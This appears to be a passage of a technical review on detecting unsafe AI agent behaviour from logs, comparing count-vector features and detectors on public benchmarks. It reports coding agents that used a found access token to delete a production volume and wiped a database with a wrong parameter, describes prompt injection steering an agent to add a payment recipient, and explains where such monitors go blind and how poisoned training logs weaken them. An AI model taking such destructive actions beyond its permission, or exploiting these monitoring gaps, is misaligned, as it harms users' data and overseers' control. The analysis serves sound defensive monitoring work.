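In April 2026, a deletion much like the one in session B happened at Railway, a company that hosts software and databases. Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. A customer's coding agent found an access token on the customer's machine and sent Railway a `volumeDelete` request with the identifier of a production volume, which is a unit of storage. Railway's systems accepted the request just as they would have accepted one from a person's command line or a deployment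 script. Railway later recovered the data. In a log of these requests, `volumeDelete` would be part of the template and the volume's identifier would be a parameter value. Unless the log also recorded who sent the request, the session's count vector would match that of any other session with a single deletion.

### What counts lose and what they keep

Parameter values are only one of the things that a count vector leaves out. The sessions in each row of this table can have identical counts:

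| Lost information | Harmless session | Harmful session |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter values | The agent sends a report to the client. | It sends the report to a stranger. |
| Order | The agent backs up a folder, then deletes it. | It deletes the folder, then runs the backup. |
| Timing | The agent makes 50 payments over a working day. | It makes 50 payments in a minute, before anyone can react. |
| Links between messages | The agent pays into an account that the user named. | It pays into an account that it read about in a stranger's e-mail. |

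A detector that reads the sequence of templates could separate the two backup sessions, but not the sessions in the other rows.

Wu, Li and Khomh (2024), in *What Information Contributes to Log-based Anomaly Detection?*, report that most earlier work removes parameter values from logs before detection. The values differ so much in format and range between systems that it is hard to find one good way to model them.

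Ndichu and colleagues note that swapping two events in a session leaves its vector unchanged. They therefore exclude attacks that consist of individually harmless events in a suspicious order. They also exclude attacks that are visible only across several sessions or machines. They do allow for attackers who choose their own addresses and file names. But their method, NLLog, masks addresses before it computes anything, so it can't detect an attack that differs from normal traffic only in an address.

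The links between messages matter especially for agents, because an agent often reads a value in one call and uses it in the next. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), a system that blocks suspicious tool calls, distinguishes argument values that came from the user's prompt from those the agent retrieved with a tool, and trusted retrievals from untrusted ones. A list of the parameter values in a session wouldn't be enough to make these distinctions, because the same account number can be legitimate or fraudulent depending on its source.

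Some differences between runs may not appear in the log. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) includes a pair of agent runs with the same eight messages and the same final action, a login to Twitter with the user's password. In the harmless run, the description of the login tool names and explains its two parameters, `username` and `password`. In the unsafe run, the parameters are called `u` and `p`, with no explanation, so the agent has to guess which one takes the password. If the log contains messages and tool calls but no tool descriptions, the two runs are identical word for word, and even a detector that reads the full text cannot distinguish them.

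A count vector records how many times each template occurred, including zero. This is enough to expose an agent that calls a tool for the first time, reads 4,000 customer files instead of the usual five, or makes a payment without the approval message that normally accompanies it.

The other two representations keep less information than the count vector. In the TF-IDF formula above, a template that occurs in every training session has a weight of zero. If `Task finished` is such a template, a run that stops halfway can have the same vector as a complete one. Some implementations add a constant to the weight to prevent this. The embedding is a mean, so it loses the totals. A session with five file reads and one e-mail has the same embedding as one with 500 reads and 100 e-mails.

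### When harm changes the counts after all

Sessions A and B have identical count vectors partly because nothing else happens in them. In practice, a harmful parameter value often comes with other unusual events. An agent may first run into an obstacle and search for a way around it. Afterwards, a program that needed the missing data may fail, and the agent may retry, investigate and try tools it rarely uses. These events can produce log messages with their own templates, so a detector may be able to recognise the disruption without reading the path.

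Engineers who monitor physical machines rely on such side effects. In *Feature Selection for Fault Detection and Prediction based on Event Log Analysis*, Li and van Leeuwen (2022) studied 12 lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips. A fault in one part of a machine can trigger events in other parts. Li and van Leeuwen counted each type of event per day and looked for unusual days. The most unusual day matched the known fault on five machines when they used all the event types (between 215 and 437 per machine), and on 11 when they used 40 selected types. In one example, an event occurred several times before the fault became detectable in the sensor data.

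The side effects were therefore in the logs, but on most machines irrelevant events hid them. Li and van Leeuwen chose the 40 types by comparing the logs with position sensors on the same machines, so they had separate evidence of when something was wrong. An agent's operator usually has no such sensor for harm.

The deletion at Railway also had side effects, but they would appear in a different log. According to AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), the agent was doing a routine task for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, when its credentials didn't match. It then searched the code and found a token in a file unrelated to the task. The agent's own trace would show the error and the search, while Railway's request log might show only the deletion. But coding agents hit errors and search files all the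 time, so these extra events may not be unusual enough to raise an alarm.

Side effects can help a detector. Suppose session B continues and the agent queries the deleted database twice. Both queries fail, so the vector becomes $(1,1,1,2,1,2,2)$. The proof no longer applies to A and B, and a detector can score them differently. If 200 harmless sessions also have the new vector, perhaps because the agent sometimes cleans up while the database is offline, flagging that vector gives a precision of 1/201, which is about 50 times the earlier precision but still poor. If no harmless session has the vector, precision is 1.

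An attack can also add a tool call. *AgentDrift* (2026) collects agent runs, some of which contain a *prompt injection*, meaning text in a tool result that tries to give the agent new instructions. When the injection succeeds, at least one later action serves the attacker. For example, a banking agent might call `add_beneficiary`, which registers a new payment recipient. The extra call stands out if users rarely ask for new recipients, but not if they do so every day. If the attacker only replaces the account number in a payment the user requested, there is no extra call.

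Side effects can also come too late. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports on a developer who had given Claude Opus 5 direct access to a website's database. The agent had already been running commands with Prisma, a database tool, when it ran `prisma migrate diff` and passed the production database as the "shadow" database, a temporary copy that Prisma empties before use. This one wrong parameter value wiped all 22 tables. A few minutes later, the agent's usual progress reports turned into alarmed messages, which might help a detector find the session afterwards but couldn't have prevented the loss. In the PocketOS case, the deletion took nine seconds, according to a post by the company's founder quoted in Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

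Count features are therefore most likely to reveal a harmful action when it fails or breaks something the agent still needs, because the consequences then appear in the same session. They are least likely to reveal an action that works at the first attempt. A mail tool returns the same success message whether the address belongs to the client or to a stranger, and the agent may finish its task without noticing the mistake. Other consequences appear only in other systems' logs or in a customer's complaint a week later. More capable agents could make such cases more common, because they need fewer retries for harmful actions as well as for useful ones.

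## How rare and new templates are weighted and scored

A detector can miss an unsafe action even when the action produces a message with its own template. The feature extractor may leave the template out of the vector, or the scoring rule may give it too little influence on the session's score. Both depend on how often, if at all, the template occurred in the training sessions.

### Four ways to represent a rare template

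Take an agent with a tool `grant_access`, which lets an outside account read the company's files. The agent called it in one of 100,000 training sessions, so `Tool grant_access called with <*>` is a rare template. After training, the developers add a tool `export_all`, which brings a new template. Feature extractors handle such templates in four ways:

1. They keep a coordinate for the template, so the count vector holds a 1 when the agent calls `grant_access` once. This doesn't work for `export_all`, because training fixes the length of the vector.
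2. They drop the template. A minimum-frequency cut might remove every template that occurs in fewer than five training sessions. This gets rid of many parsing errors, but also of `grant_access`.
3. They map it to a shared "unknown" symbol, which has one coordinate for all new templates and sometimes for the rare ones too.
4. They give it a zero vector. This happens with template embeddings when none of the template's words has a vector.

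A default setting may determine which of these an operator gets. The feature extractor from LogPAI, a team that publishes log-analysis tools, drops new templates unless the user asks for a coordinate for unknown templates. That coordinate counts the distinct unknown templates in a session, so 500 calls to `export_all` count the same as one. It is also zero in every training session, unless the user sets a minimum frequency that moves some rare templates into it.

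Xiao and colleagues used both a shared symbol and zero vectors for new templates in BGL. They trained on the first 70% of the log, which contained 1,524 templates, and another 1,222 appeared later. In their count vectors, all 1,222 share one coordinate, so a harmless new status message and a new fatal error look the same. Their embeddings can use any familiar words in a new template, but 418 of the new templates had none and got a zero vector. If one line in a window of 100 has such a template, the window's vector points in the same direction as the mean of the other 99 lines' vectors and is 1% shorter.

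Training the word vectors on all the templates, including the later ones, raised the average precision of their best detector on this split from 0.68 to 0.80. This also changed the vectors of familiar templates, so having fewer zero vectors may explain only part of the gain. In a more extreme test, they trained the word vectors on the 29 HDFS templates and applied them to BGL. Two thirds of the BGL windows became zero vectors, and a detector has to give all of those the same score.

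### The weight of a single occurrence

With its own coordinate, a rare template can get a large weight from inverse document frequency, the second factor in TF-IDF. For 100,000 training sessions, the weights are:

| Training sessions with the template | Weight |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 9.2 |
| 1 | 11.5 |
| 0 | Undefined |

One call to `grant_access` therefore weighs as much as about 17 messages whose template occurs in half of the sessions. But the logarithm keeps the weights of rare templates close together. A template that occurs in one session weighs only 25% more than one that occurs in ten sessions.

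Calculating the weight of a template that never occurred in training would require dividing by zero, so LogPAI adds 0.00000001 to the number of sessions containing the template. If the unknown coordinate was empty throughout training, its weight is then $\ln(100{,}000/10^{-8})$, or 29.9. This weight depends on the constant the programmers chose, not on how suspicious a new template is.

### What each detector does with the template

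The table shows how one message usually affects a session's score when `grant_access` has its own coordinate and the unknown coordinate, if there is one, was empty in training.

| Detector | `grant_access` (in one training session) | `export_all` (in none) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Depends on the label of that one session | None |
| Tree ensembles | Often none | None |
| Principal component analysis | Large with TF-IDF | Large with an unknown coordinate, otherwise none |
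| Isolation forest | Usually none | None |
| k-means | Often large with TF-IDF | Large with an unknown coordinate, otherwise none |
| Rarity score | Large before averaging | None, or a slight decrease |
| Out-of-vocabulary detector | None | Increases the score by one |
| DeepLog | Usually an alarm | Always an alarm |

**Logistic regression** is a supervised method that multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight and converts the sum into a probability. The weight for `grant_access` comes from a single labelled session. If that session was normal, a call to the tool slightly lowers the predicted probability of an anomaly. Most versions also penalise large weights, which limits the effect of one example. Xiao and colleagues partly offset this limit by dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation. For a template that appears in one of 100,000 sessions, the standard deviation is about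 0.003, so a count of 1 becomes roughly 316. The unknown coordinate is empty in training, so the penalty keeps its weight at zero and multiplying by 29.9 makes no difference.

**Tree ensembles**, such as random forests and XGBoost, combine many decision trees, each of which divides the training sessions by conditions such as "the count of template 12 is above 0.5". A condition on `grant_access` would split off one session and leave 99,999 together, which rarely improves the classification as much as other conditions do. Random forests also train each tree on a random resample of the sessions, which omits any given session about 37% of the time. A coordinate that is empty in every training session can't divide them at all, because they all have the same value.

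**Principal component analysis** (PCA) is unsupervised. It finds the few directions in which the training vectors vary most and measures how much of a new vector lies outside them. If the columns of $P$ are those directions, the score of session $x$ is

$$\text{SPE}(x)=\lVert (I-PP^{\top})x\rVert^2$$

Templates that normally increase together, such as "request sent" and "reply received", lie along PCA's main directions and add little to the score, the squared prediction error (SPE). A template that appears in only one training session hardly varies in training, so almost all of its weight remains outside those directions. A call to `grant_access` adds about 1 to the score with raw counts and about 132 with TF-IDF. A new template adds nothing if the extractor drops it, but about 900 if it goes into LogPAI's empty unknown coordinate, which has a weight of 29.9. That coordinate may outweigh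 everything else in PCA, but logistic regression can't use it.

*Try with Simpler* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured how new templates affect PCA on Spirit, using three training sets of equal size and one test set. F1 was 0.94 when 283 templates were absent from the training set, 0.87 with 311 and 0.74 with 404. Three training sets are a small sample, and they may have differed in other ways. The paper then replaced the counts with word vectors trained on general text, so that a new template made of ordinary words gets a usable vector. With these vectors, average F1 over five datasets was 0.96, close to the 0.98 of the best supervised detector in the comparison.

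**Isolation forest** repeatedly picks a random coordinate and a random cut between its lowest and highest values. Sessions that end up alone after few cuts get high scores. In the standard implementation, each of 100 trees uses a sample of 256 training sessions. There is about a 77% chance that no sample includes the one session with `grant_access`. In that case, the `grant_access` coordinate is zero throughout every sample, so no tree can cut on it.

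**k-means** groups the training vectors into clusters and scores a session by its distance from the nearest cluster centre. Like PCA, it can give `grant_access` a large effect on the score. But if the earlier `grant_access` session formed its own cluster, a similar session will be close to that cluster's centre and score low.

The next two methods come from *Efficiency of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Methods on Software Logs* (2023), which applied them to words and other terms as well as templates. The **rarity score** is the mean negative log frequency of the terms in a session or line. A new term has no frequency, so it adds nothing to the sum, and it lowers the mean if the detector includes it in the number of terms. The **out-of-vocabulary detector** counts the terms that never occurred in training, so a single call to `grant_access` in training is enough to exclude that template from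 the count.

**DeepLog** reads the latest templates in a session and assigns each known template a probability of coming next. Yang and colleagues explain that DeepLog classifies the whole session as anomalous if the template that follows isn't among the most probable candidates. `export_all` can't be a candidate because it wasn't in the training data. `grant_access` appeared there once, which will rarely make it probable enough.

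### One unusual message among 400

A detector that gives a rare message a high score may still give the session a low one. Suppose that a session has 400 messages, 399 with a rarity of 1 and one call to `grant_access` with a rarity of 11.5. The mean is

$$\frac{399\times 1+11.5}{400}\approx 1.03$$

Without the call, the session's mean rarity would be 1.00. A harmless session of 400 messages scores slightly higher than the session with the call if 11 of its messages have a rarity of 2. The same call has a larger effect in a shorter session, raising the mean to 1.53 in a session of 20 messages, which is about the average length for HDFS. A method that works well on HDFS may therefore fail on long agent runs, even if the unusual event is just as rare.

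Taking the maximum instead of the mean gives the long session a score of 11.5. But every session containing a template seen in only one training session then gets the same score, even if the template is a parsing error. There can be many such templates. Le and Zhang found 1,165 that occur only once in BGL. A compromise is to average only the few rarest messages. Averaging the five rarest in the example gives (11.5 + 4)/5, or 3.1.

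DeepLog flags a session if even one template is unexpected, so its rule resembles taking a maximum over the messages. If each normal message has a 0.1% chance of being unexpected, independently of the others, DeepLog flags about 2% of normal sessions with 19 messages and 33% of those with 400. Alarms on single messages therefore produce more false positives in long sessions, but averaging makes long sessions with one unsafe action harder to find.

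### Four detectors on seven logs

*Fast Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Methods on Software Logs* (Nyyssölä, Mäntylä and Wang, 2026) is the most extensive comparison of simple unsupervised detectors. It compares isolation forest, k-means, the rarity score and the out-of-vocabulary detector on seven datasets: HDFS, BGL, Thunderbird, Spirit, the supercomputer log Liberty, the small Hadoop dataset, and LO2Token, which contains one service's logs from correct runs and deliberate error tests.

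They represented the logs as words, three-character sequences, or Drain templates. They also varied three preprocessing choices: whether to remove anomalies from the training data, whether to shuffle the data before splitting it, and whether to keep only the message text of each line. They ran each of the resulting 672 combinations five times. The training set was 5% of the data, except for Hadoop, where it was half. They scored each line separately in the four supercomputer logs, so a long session couldn't dilute the effect of a rare template.

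| Setting | Mean AUROC | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Anomalies left in the training data | 0.538 | 0.557 |
| Anomalies removed | 0.702 | 0.653 |
| Words | 0.656 | 0.630 |
| Three-character sequences | 0.656 | 0.625 |
| Templates | 0.549 | 0.560 |
| Isolation forest | 0.573 | 0.589 |
| k-means | 0.649 | 0.616 |
| Rarity score | 0.598 | 0.642 |
| Out-of-vocabulary detector | 0.662 | 0.573 |

The F1 scores need careful reading because Nyyssölä and colleagues used the labels to choose alarm thresholds, as they point out. F1 also depends heavily on how common the anomalies are. Hadoop had the highest mean F1, 0.884, but 43 of its 54 sessions are anomalous, so flagging every session would score 0.89. AUROC is more informative here, and by that measure removing anomalies from the training data helped even more.

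The dataset mattered more than any other factor. Parsing reduced performance on average, but it helped on HDFS and LO2Token and hurt on Spirit and Thunderbird. One plausible reason is that a session in HDFS or LO2Token contains many templates, while a single line from the Spirit or Thunderbird supercomputer logs contains only one. Neither keeping only the message text nor shuffling made much difference on average, although shuffling raised the mean AUROC of a supervised decision tree from 0.87 to 0.95.

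With clean training data, the out-of-vocabulary detector was nearly perfect on Liberty and did very well on the other supercomputer logs, where finding anomalies mostly means finding new messages. A plain new-template rule also scores highly on BGL. When anomalies remained in the training data, many of the detector's runs had an AUROC of exactly 0.5, the chance level. On LO2Token it did badly even with clean data, because the lines typical of failed runs also occur in normal runs, but less often. `grant_access` would cause the same problem if a few customers had a legitimate use for it.

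The other detectors had the opposite weakness. HDFS was the easiest dataset, and almost all detectors did well on it even with anomalies in the training data, because its anomalies are also rare. Removing those anomalies reduced performance. Nyyssölä and colleagues suspect this left more terms outside the vocabulary, which these detectors can't handle. On Spirit, where two thirds of lines are anomalous, most detectors did worse than chance without the filter because they gave the common anomalies low scores.

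Nyyssölä and colleagues didn't tune the detectors' own settings, so better results may be possible. Still, no detector or representation was best on all seven logs, so it is hard to predict from these logs what would work on an agent's log.

### Unsafe behaviour in the training logs

Removing anomalies from the training data requires someone to identify them. As a practical alternative, Nyyssölä and colleagues suggest training on days when engineers confirm that the system was stable. This makes sense for crashes and hardware faults, but an agent can give a stranger access to files on a day when every server works normally, and discovering this may require reading the runs.

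Clean data wouldn't solve every problem either. In *A Comprehensive Study of Machine Learning Techniques for Log-Based Anomaly Detection*, Ali, Boufaied and colleagues (2023) found that detectors trained only on normal logs were significantly less accurate than supervised ones.

The damage from contamination depends on the scoring rule and on how often the unsafe behaviour occurred. If the agent wrongly called `grant_access` in even one of the 100,000 training sessions, the out-of-vocabulary detector can no longer flag that template. The template's TF-IDF weight declines gradually, from 11.5 if the call occurred in one session to 6.9 for 100 sessions and 2.3 for 10,000. PCA squares the weight, so the template's contribution to the PCA score falls from 132 to about 5, and further if the template varies enough to become part of a main direction. With enough examples, k-means may form a cluster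 around the unsafe sessions, and DeepLog may learn to predict the call. Unsupervised detectors are therefore less likely to flag an unsafe behaviour the more often the agent repeats it in the training sessions.

In experiments, small amounts of contamination often do limited harm. The detector in *ContraLog* (2026) normally trains only on normal sessions. On HDFS, its performance declined moderately with up to 2% contamination, but F1 fell to 0.62 at 5%. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) compared 11 detectors on data from a water treatment testbed and found that their scores on clean data didn't predict their robustness to contamination. PCA and isolation forest were among the more stable. These results come from sensor data and may not apply to template counts. The HDFS experiment is more relevant, but it mixed in random anomalous sessions rather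 than a single unsafe behavior that the agent repeats every day.

That difference also limits methods for cleaning training data. *RoCA* (2025), a paper on time series, describes a common approach, which is to train a model, leave out the examples it fits poorly, and train again. *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) instead tracks how well a neural network reconstructs each example early in training. Both methods rely on anomalies being harder to model than normal data. Sessions with an unsafe action that recurs daily are easy to model, so these methods are likely to keep them.

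Operators also can't avoid the problem by never retraining the detector. *LLM meets ML* (Hadadi, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which 25–40% of log statements changed during their lifetime. New templates are therefore often harmless results of software updates, although the paper notes that new kinds of attack can produce them too. Without retraining, an out-of-vocabulary detector would flag every session that uses `export_all`, even after the tool had become routine.

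*OMLog* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector that starts updating itself whenever a new template appears. A second model selects recent sessions that look normal with high confidence, and the detector learns from those, which saves people from labelling sessions. F1 was 0.94 on HDFS and 0.65 on BGL. But if the second model accepts a session in which the agent misused `export_all`, the detector learns from the misuse as if it were normal, just when the new template would have been most noticeable.

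An attacker could exploit the same weakness. Xiao and colleagues warn that someone who can influence unlabelled logs could change the vocabulary and the inverse document frequencies without changing any labels. For example, an attacker who got the agent to call `grant_access` harmlessly in 1,000 of the 100,000 sessions would reduce the template's weight from 11.5 to 4.6 before the harmful call.

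## Which anomalies the public benchmarks contain

Count features lose information at every stage, yet detectors that use little else often reach F1 scores above 0.95 on the public benchmarks, largely because of what those benchmarks label as anomalous.

### Removing order, timing and wording

In *What Information Contributes to Log-based Anomaly Detection?*, Wu and colleagues built a supervised detector whose input they could change piece by piece. The detector is a Transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. It processes all the messages in a session at once, so it ignores their order unless the programmer adds a code for each position. Without that code, it represents a session as an unordered collection of templates, much as a count vector does.

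Drain supplied the templates, and MiniLM turned each one into a vector. Wu and colleagues trained the detector on these vectors alone, then with position codes, then with codes for the seconds since the session's first message. They used 80% of each log for training. BGL, Spirit and Thunderbird have no natural sessions, so they cut them into overlapping stretches of 128 to 512 lines. The F1 scores were:

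| Log | Templates only | With order | With timing | Timing only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDFS | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.992 | 0.772 |
| BGL | 0.993 | 0.994 | 0.984 | 0.471 |
| Spirit | 0.971 | 0.976 | 0.955 | 0.192 |
| Thunderbird | 0.992 | 0.986 | 0.988 | 0.670 |

Including event order changed F1 by at most 0.006, and including timing lowered it slightly on every log. Timing alone revealed many anomalies in HDFS and Thunderbird, but the templates also revealed those.

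To test how much the wording of templates matters, Wu and colleagues replaced each template's vector with random numbers. The detector could still distinguish templates but had no information about their wording. F1 stayed at 0.996 on HDFS and fell to 0.919 on BGL and 0.868 on Spirit. So most of the signal is in which templates occur and how often. The wording probably helps on BGL and Spirit because their test data come from a later period and contain new templates. A new template's wording may resemble that of a familiar one, but a random vector doesn't capture the resemblance.

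Simpler detectors didn't always make good use of the counts. Wu and colleagues gave ordinary count vectors to a nearest-neighbour classifier, a decision tree and a small neural network. All three scored at least 0.994 on HDFS, but none scored above 0.612 on BGL, where the decision tree found 99.5% of the anomalies at a precision of only 0.44. On Spirit and Thunderbird, the tree scored 0.981 and 0.990, while the neural network scored 0.238 and 0.584. Wu and colleagues attributed this to the varying lengths of the log sequences, since a sequence of 500 lines has much larger counts than one of 130.

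None of these detectors received parameter values, so an F1 of 0.97 or more means that a detector can find nearly all the labelled anomalies in these four logs from templates alone.

### Older classifiers against deep learning

If the templates contain the information needed to detect anomalies, an old classifier should do about as well as a deep neural network. Ali and colleagues tested this on seven datasets, trying so many combinations of settings and window lengths that tuning took more than five years of computing time. Their older supervised methods were a support vector machine (SVM) and a random forest. Their deep methods were LSTM and LogRobust, which read templates in order, and NeuralLog, Le and Zhang's detector, which skips parsing. They also ran NeuralLog on Drain's templates.

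| Dataset | SVM | Random forest | LSTM | LogRobust | NeuralLog, raw text | NeuralLog, templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDFS | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.983 | 0.956 |
| Hadoop | 0.906 | 0.898 | 0.906 | 0.906 | 0.909 | 0.909 |
| F-dataset | 0.898 | 0.966 | 0.763 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hades | 0.939 | 0.727 | 0.831 | 0.685 | 0.840 | 0.493 |
| BGL | 0.949 | 0.855 | 0.904 | 0.976 | 0.999 | 0.992 |
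| Thunderbird | 0.991 | 0.982 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Spirit | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.956 | 0.978 | 1.000 | 0.999 |

The SVM and the random forest received an average of template embeddings rather than raw counts. The average is the same for any two sessions with identical count vectors. This input was enough for an F1 above 0.98 on HDFS and Thunderbird.

Ali and colleagues found no significant difference in F1 between the supervised methods (p = 0.88). This is only weak evidence that the methods are equally good, because each has just seven scores and the gaps on single datasets are large. The F-dataset, which comes from OpenStack, a set of programs for running a cloud service, has only 451 anomalous sessions. Three of the deep detectors found none of the anomalies in its test set. Ali and colleagues say this is probably because the detectors had too few examples to learn from. On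 BGL, NeuralLog run on raw text beat the random forest by 0.14.

The Hadoop scores are again nearly useless, because flagging every session would give an F1 of 0.91. Five of the six detectors flagged every normal session as anomalous, and the random forest correctly classified about 3% of them as normal.

### Simple rules on HDFS

*A Critical Review of Common Log Data Sets* concludes that these datasets don't require even the older classifiers. Landauer, Skopik and Wurzenberger used 1% of the normal HDFS sessions as training data and applied simple rules to all other sessions, including the 16,838 anomalous ones.

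| The rule flags a session if | Anomalies found | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It contains a new template | 6,065 | 95 | 0.527 |
| It has an unusual length | 6,232 | 56 | 0.539 |
| It contains unusual pairs of consecutive templates | 13,535 | 1,311 | 0.854 |
| It contains unusual runs of three templates | 15,715 | 3,273 | 0.877 |
| Its count vector is far from all training vectors | 16,674 | 1,373 | 0.956 |

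The rule based on counts did better than the two based on order. On another copy of HDFS, a program by Landauer, Skopik, Höld and Wurzenberger called *count vector clustering* does better still. It sums the differences between two count vectors across all coordinates and also flags every session with a new template. It missed 12 anomalies and raised 376 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.989, while a rule based on short runs of templates scored 0.951.

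The count vectors show why this works. More than half of the normal sessions (300,011) have the same vector, with 22 messages. Of the three most common anomalous vectors, one has only four messages and another has only two. Together, these two account for 6,175 sessions, over a third of all the anomalies. The remaining vector has the usual 22 messages plus one with a different template.

The HDFS labels also depend on counts. Xu and colleagues labelled count vectors instead of sessions, so a block could be labelled an anomaly only if its counts looked abnormal. If a machine outside the cluster had sent a block's data, but the block had the usual messages in the usual numbers, it would have received the same label as the 300,000 normal blocks with the same vector. HDFS therefore can't contain labelled anomalies that show only in a parameter value, even if any occurred on the cluster in 2008.

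### Measured collisions in HDFS

In the version of HDFS that Landauer, Skopik and Wurzenberger used, 316 anomalous sessions (1.9% of them) share a count vector with a normal session, which would not happen if every vector had one label. The likely reason for the discrepancy is that different copies of HDFS have slightly different templates. Landauer and colleagues' version has 666 distinct count vectors, compared with 680 for Xu and colleagues and 589 for Xiao and colleagues, who also found vectors with both labels.

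The 316 sessions have nine vectors between them, which they share with 230 normal sessions. A detector that flags all nine gets 316 hits and 230 false alarms, a precision of 0.58 within the group. If it classifies every other vector correctly, its F1 on the whole dataset is

$$F_1=\frac{2\times 16{,}838}{2\times 16{,}838+230}\approx 0.993$$

A detector that uses only count vectors can therefore reach an F1 of at least 0.993 on HDFS. Reading the templates in order would resolve most of the collisions, since only 17 anomalous sessions have the same full sequence as a normal one, but it would raise F1 by at most 0.007. The total gain would still be at most 0.007 if the detector also read the parameter values, so a researcher could hardly use HDFS to show that a detector handles those values well.

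The low collision rate is weak evidence about other systems, because it measures how often *labelled* anomalies in HDFS have the same counts as normal sessions, and those labels themselves depend on counts.

### A list of normal templates for BGL

BGL has a label for every line, so Landauer, Skopik and Wurzenberger also tested a rule on single lines. Each line has only one template, so such a rule amounts to a list of templates.

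They drew 1% of the normal lines (43,992) at random and listed their templates. Then they flagged every other line whose template wasn't on the list. This rule, built without any anomalous lines, caught 348,532 of 348,698 anomalous lines and raised 4,912 false alarms among nearly 4.4 million normal lines. Its recall was 99.95% and its precision 98.6%.

The rule was tested under favourable conditions. A random sample covers all seven months of the log, so the list includes normal templates that first appeared near the end. A detector trained only on the early months does much worse. The rule also requires a sample known to be normal. Still, the result shows that nearly all alerts in BGL have templates that rarely or never occur in normal lines.

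### Three scores for every anomalous message

Wittkopp and colleagues measured this directly for Thunderbird, Spirit and BGL. For each anomalous message $m$, the template score $\alpha$ is, as before, the share of messages with its template that are anomalous. The attribute score $\beta$ and the contextual score $\gamma$ apply the same ratio to its parameter values and its surroundings:

$$\beta(m)=\max_{v\in m}\frac{A(v)}{A(v)+N(v)}$$

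$$\gamma(m)=\frac{A(C)}{A(C)+N(C)}$$

Here $v$ ranges over the parameter values of $m$, and $C$ is the set of templates in the ten preceding lines. $A$ is the number of anomalous messages with that value or context, and $N$ is the number of normal ones.

For example, an alert might concern a disk on a machine called `node17`. If no normal message has the same template, $\alpha$ is 1. If the name `node17` occurs in 70 anomalous and 30 normal messages, and the alert contains no other values, $\beta$ is 0.7. If the same ten-line context precedes one anomalous message and three normal ones, $\gamma$ is 0.25. At a threshold of 0.7, the alert is both a template anomaly and an attribute anomaly.

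Wittkopp and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.6 to 1.0, using the first five million lines of Thunderbird and Spirit and all of BGL:

| | Thunderbird | Spirit | BGL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomalous messages | 226,287 | 764,891 | 348,460 |
| Templates in normal messages | 969 | 1,121 | 802 |
| Templates in anomalous messages | 17 | 23 | 58 |
| Templates in both | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Template anomalies at threshold 1.0 | Over 99% | Over 99% | About 80% |
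| Attribute anomalies at low thresholds | Almost 100% | About 50% | None |
| Attribute anomalies at high thresholds | None | None | None |
| Contextual anomalies | 2–13% | 14–63% | Over 91% up to threshold 0.9 |

A threshold of 1.0 is strict because a single normal message with the same template disqualifies an anomaly. Over 99% of the anomalies in Thunderbird and Spirit still meet this threshold. A detector could catch all of these without false alarms using only the right list of templates.

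The attribute anomalies in Thunderbird and Spirit are weak evidence against this, because $\beta$ only measures how often a value appears in anomalous messages. If a machine with a broken disk writes thousands of alerts, its name gets a high score even though the name itself is normal. In Thunderbird, all the template anomalies are also attribute anomalies up to a threshold of 0.7. Above that, the attribute anomalies disappear, because their values also occur in normal messages.

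The finding that BGL has no attribute anomalies may depend on the parser, which determines what counts as a parameter value. With the over-general template `machine check <*>` that Le and Zhang found, the word "interrupt" is a parameter value, and the alert might count as an attribute anomaly. Wittkopp and colleagues also used a version of Drain and got 850 templates in total, far fewer than the 2,746 of Xiao and colleagues, so the settings affect how many templates the parser produces. At a threshold of 1.0, 68,372 of the BGL anomalies fit none of the three types. The number falls to 2,646 at a threshold of 0.9, so most of these anomalies have a template or context that is nearly always anomalous.

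### Almost all of Thunderbird's anomalies share one template

In the Thunderbird excerpt, 226,071 of the 226,287 anomalous messages have the same template. A detector that flags this template and misses every other anomaly has a recall of

$$\frac{226{,}071}{226{,}287}\approx 0.999$$

Its precision is perfect because no normal message has this template, so its F1 is also above 0.999. It has found only one of the 17 anomalous templates, but the other 16 account for just the remaining 216 anomalous messages, so finding them barely changes the score. Similarly, the two templates about a faulty disk drive make up 99.4% of the anomalies in Spirit, so a detector could miss the other 21 templates and still have a recall of 0.994.

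These figures apply to detectors that score single lines. When a detector scores windows of 100 lines instead, each window counts once, no matter how many alerts it contains. This reduces the influence of long bursts but doesn't add new kinds of anomaly.

Wittkopp (2024), in *A Layered Architecture for Log Analysis in Complex IT Systems*, a dissertation, also counts how many different texts the anomalous lines contain. The same five million lines of Thunderbird span only nine days. Their anomalous lines consist of 32 distinct texts, with every parameter value still in place. Once placeholders stand in for hexadecimal values and larger numbers, the totals are:

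| Log | Anomalous lines | Distinct anomalous lines | Distinct normal lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thunderbird | 226,287 | 21 | 42,671 |
| Spirit | 764,890 | 49 | 886,244 |
| BGL | 348,460 | 2,303 | 48,808 |

Wittkopp found the same pattern in a private dataset from the disk controllers of a cloud provider, so the age of these logs probably doesn't explain it. Only 28 of that dataset's 196,820 anomalous lines are distinct. Repetition seems to be typical of hardware faults, since a broken part can trigger the same error message thousands of times before someone replaces it. By contrast, an agent that deletes the wrong database may do so only once, and the resulting log message may look like many harmless ones.

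### Anomalies that show only in a value

Wittkopp and colleagues also trained five unsupervised detectors and measured how well each found the three types of anomaly, at a threshold of 0.7. One of the five, A2Log, is a neural network that reads parameter values as well as templates. A2Log and DeepLog found almost all the anomalies on Thunderbird. On Spirit, their F1 scores were around 0.85 for template anomalies, 0.75 for attribute anomalies and 0.7 for contextual ones. On BGL, A2Log scored about 0.3 for template and contextual anomalies, DeepLog about 0.27, and PCA about 0.14.

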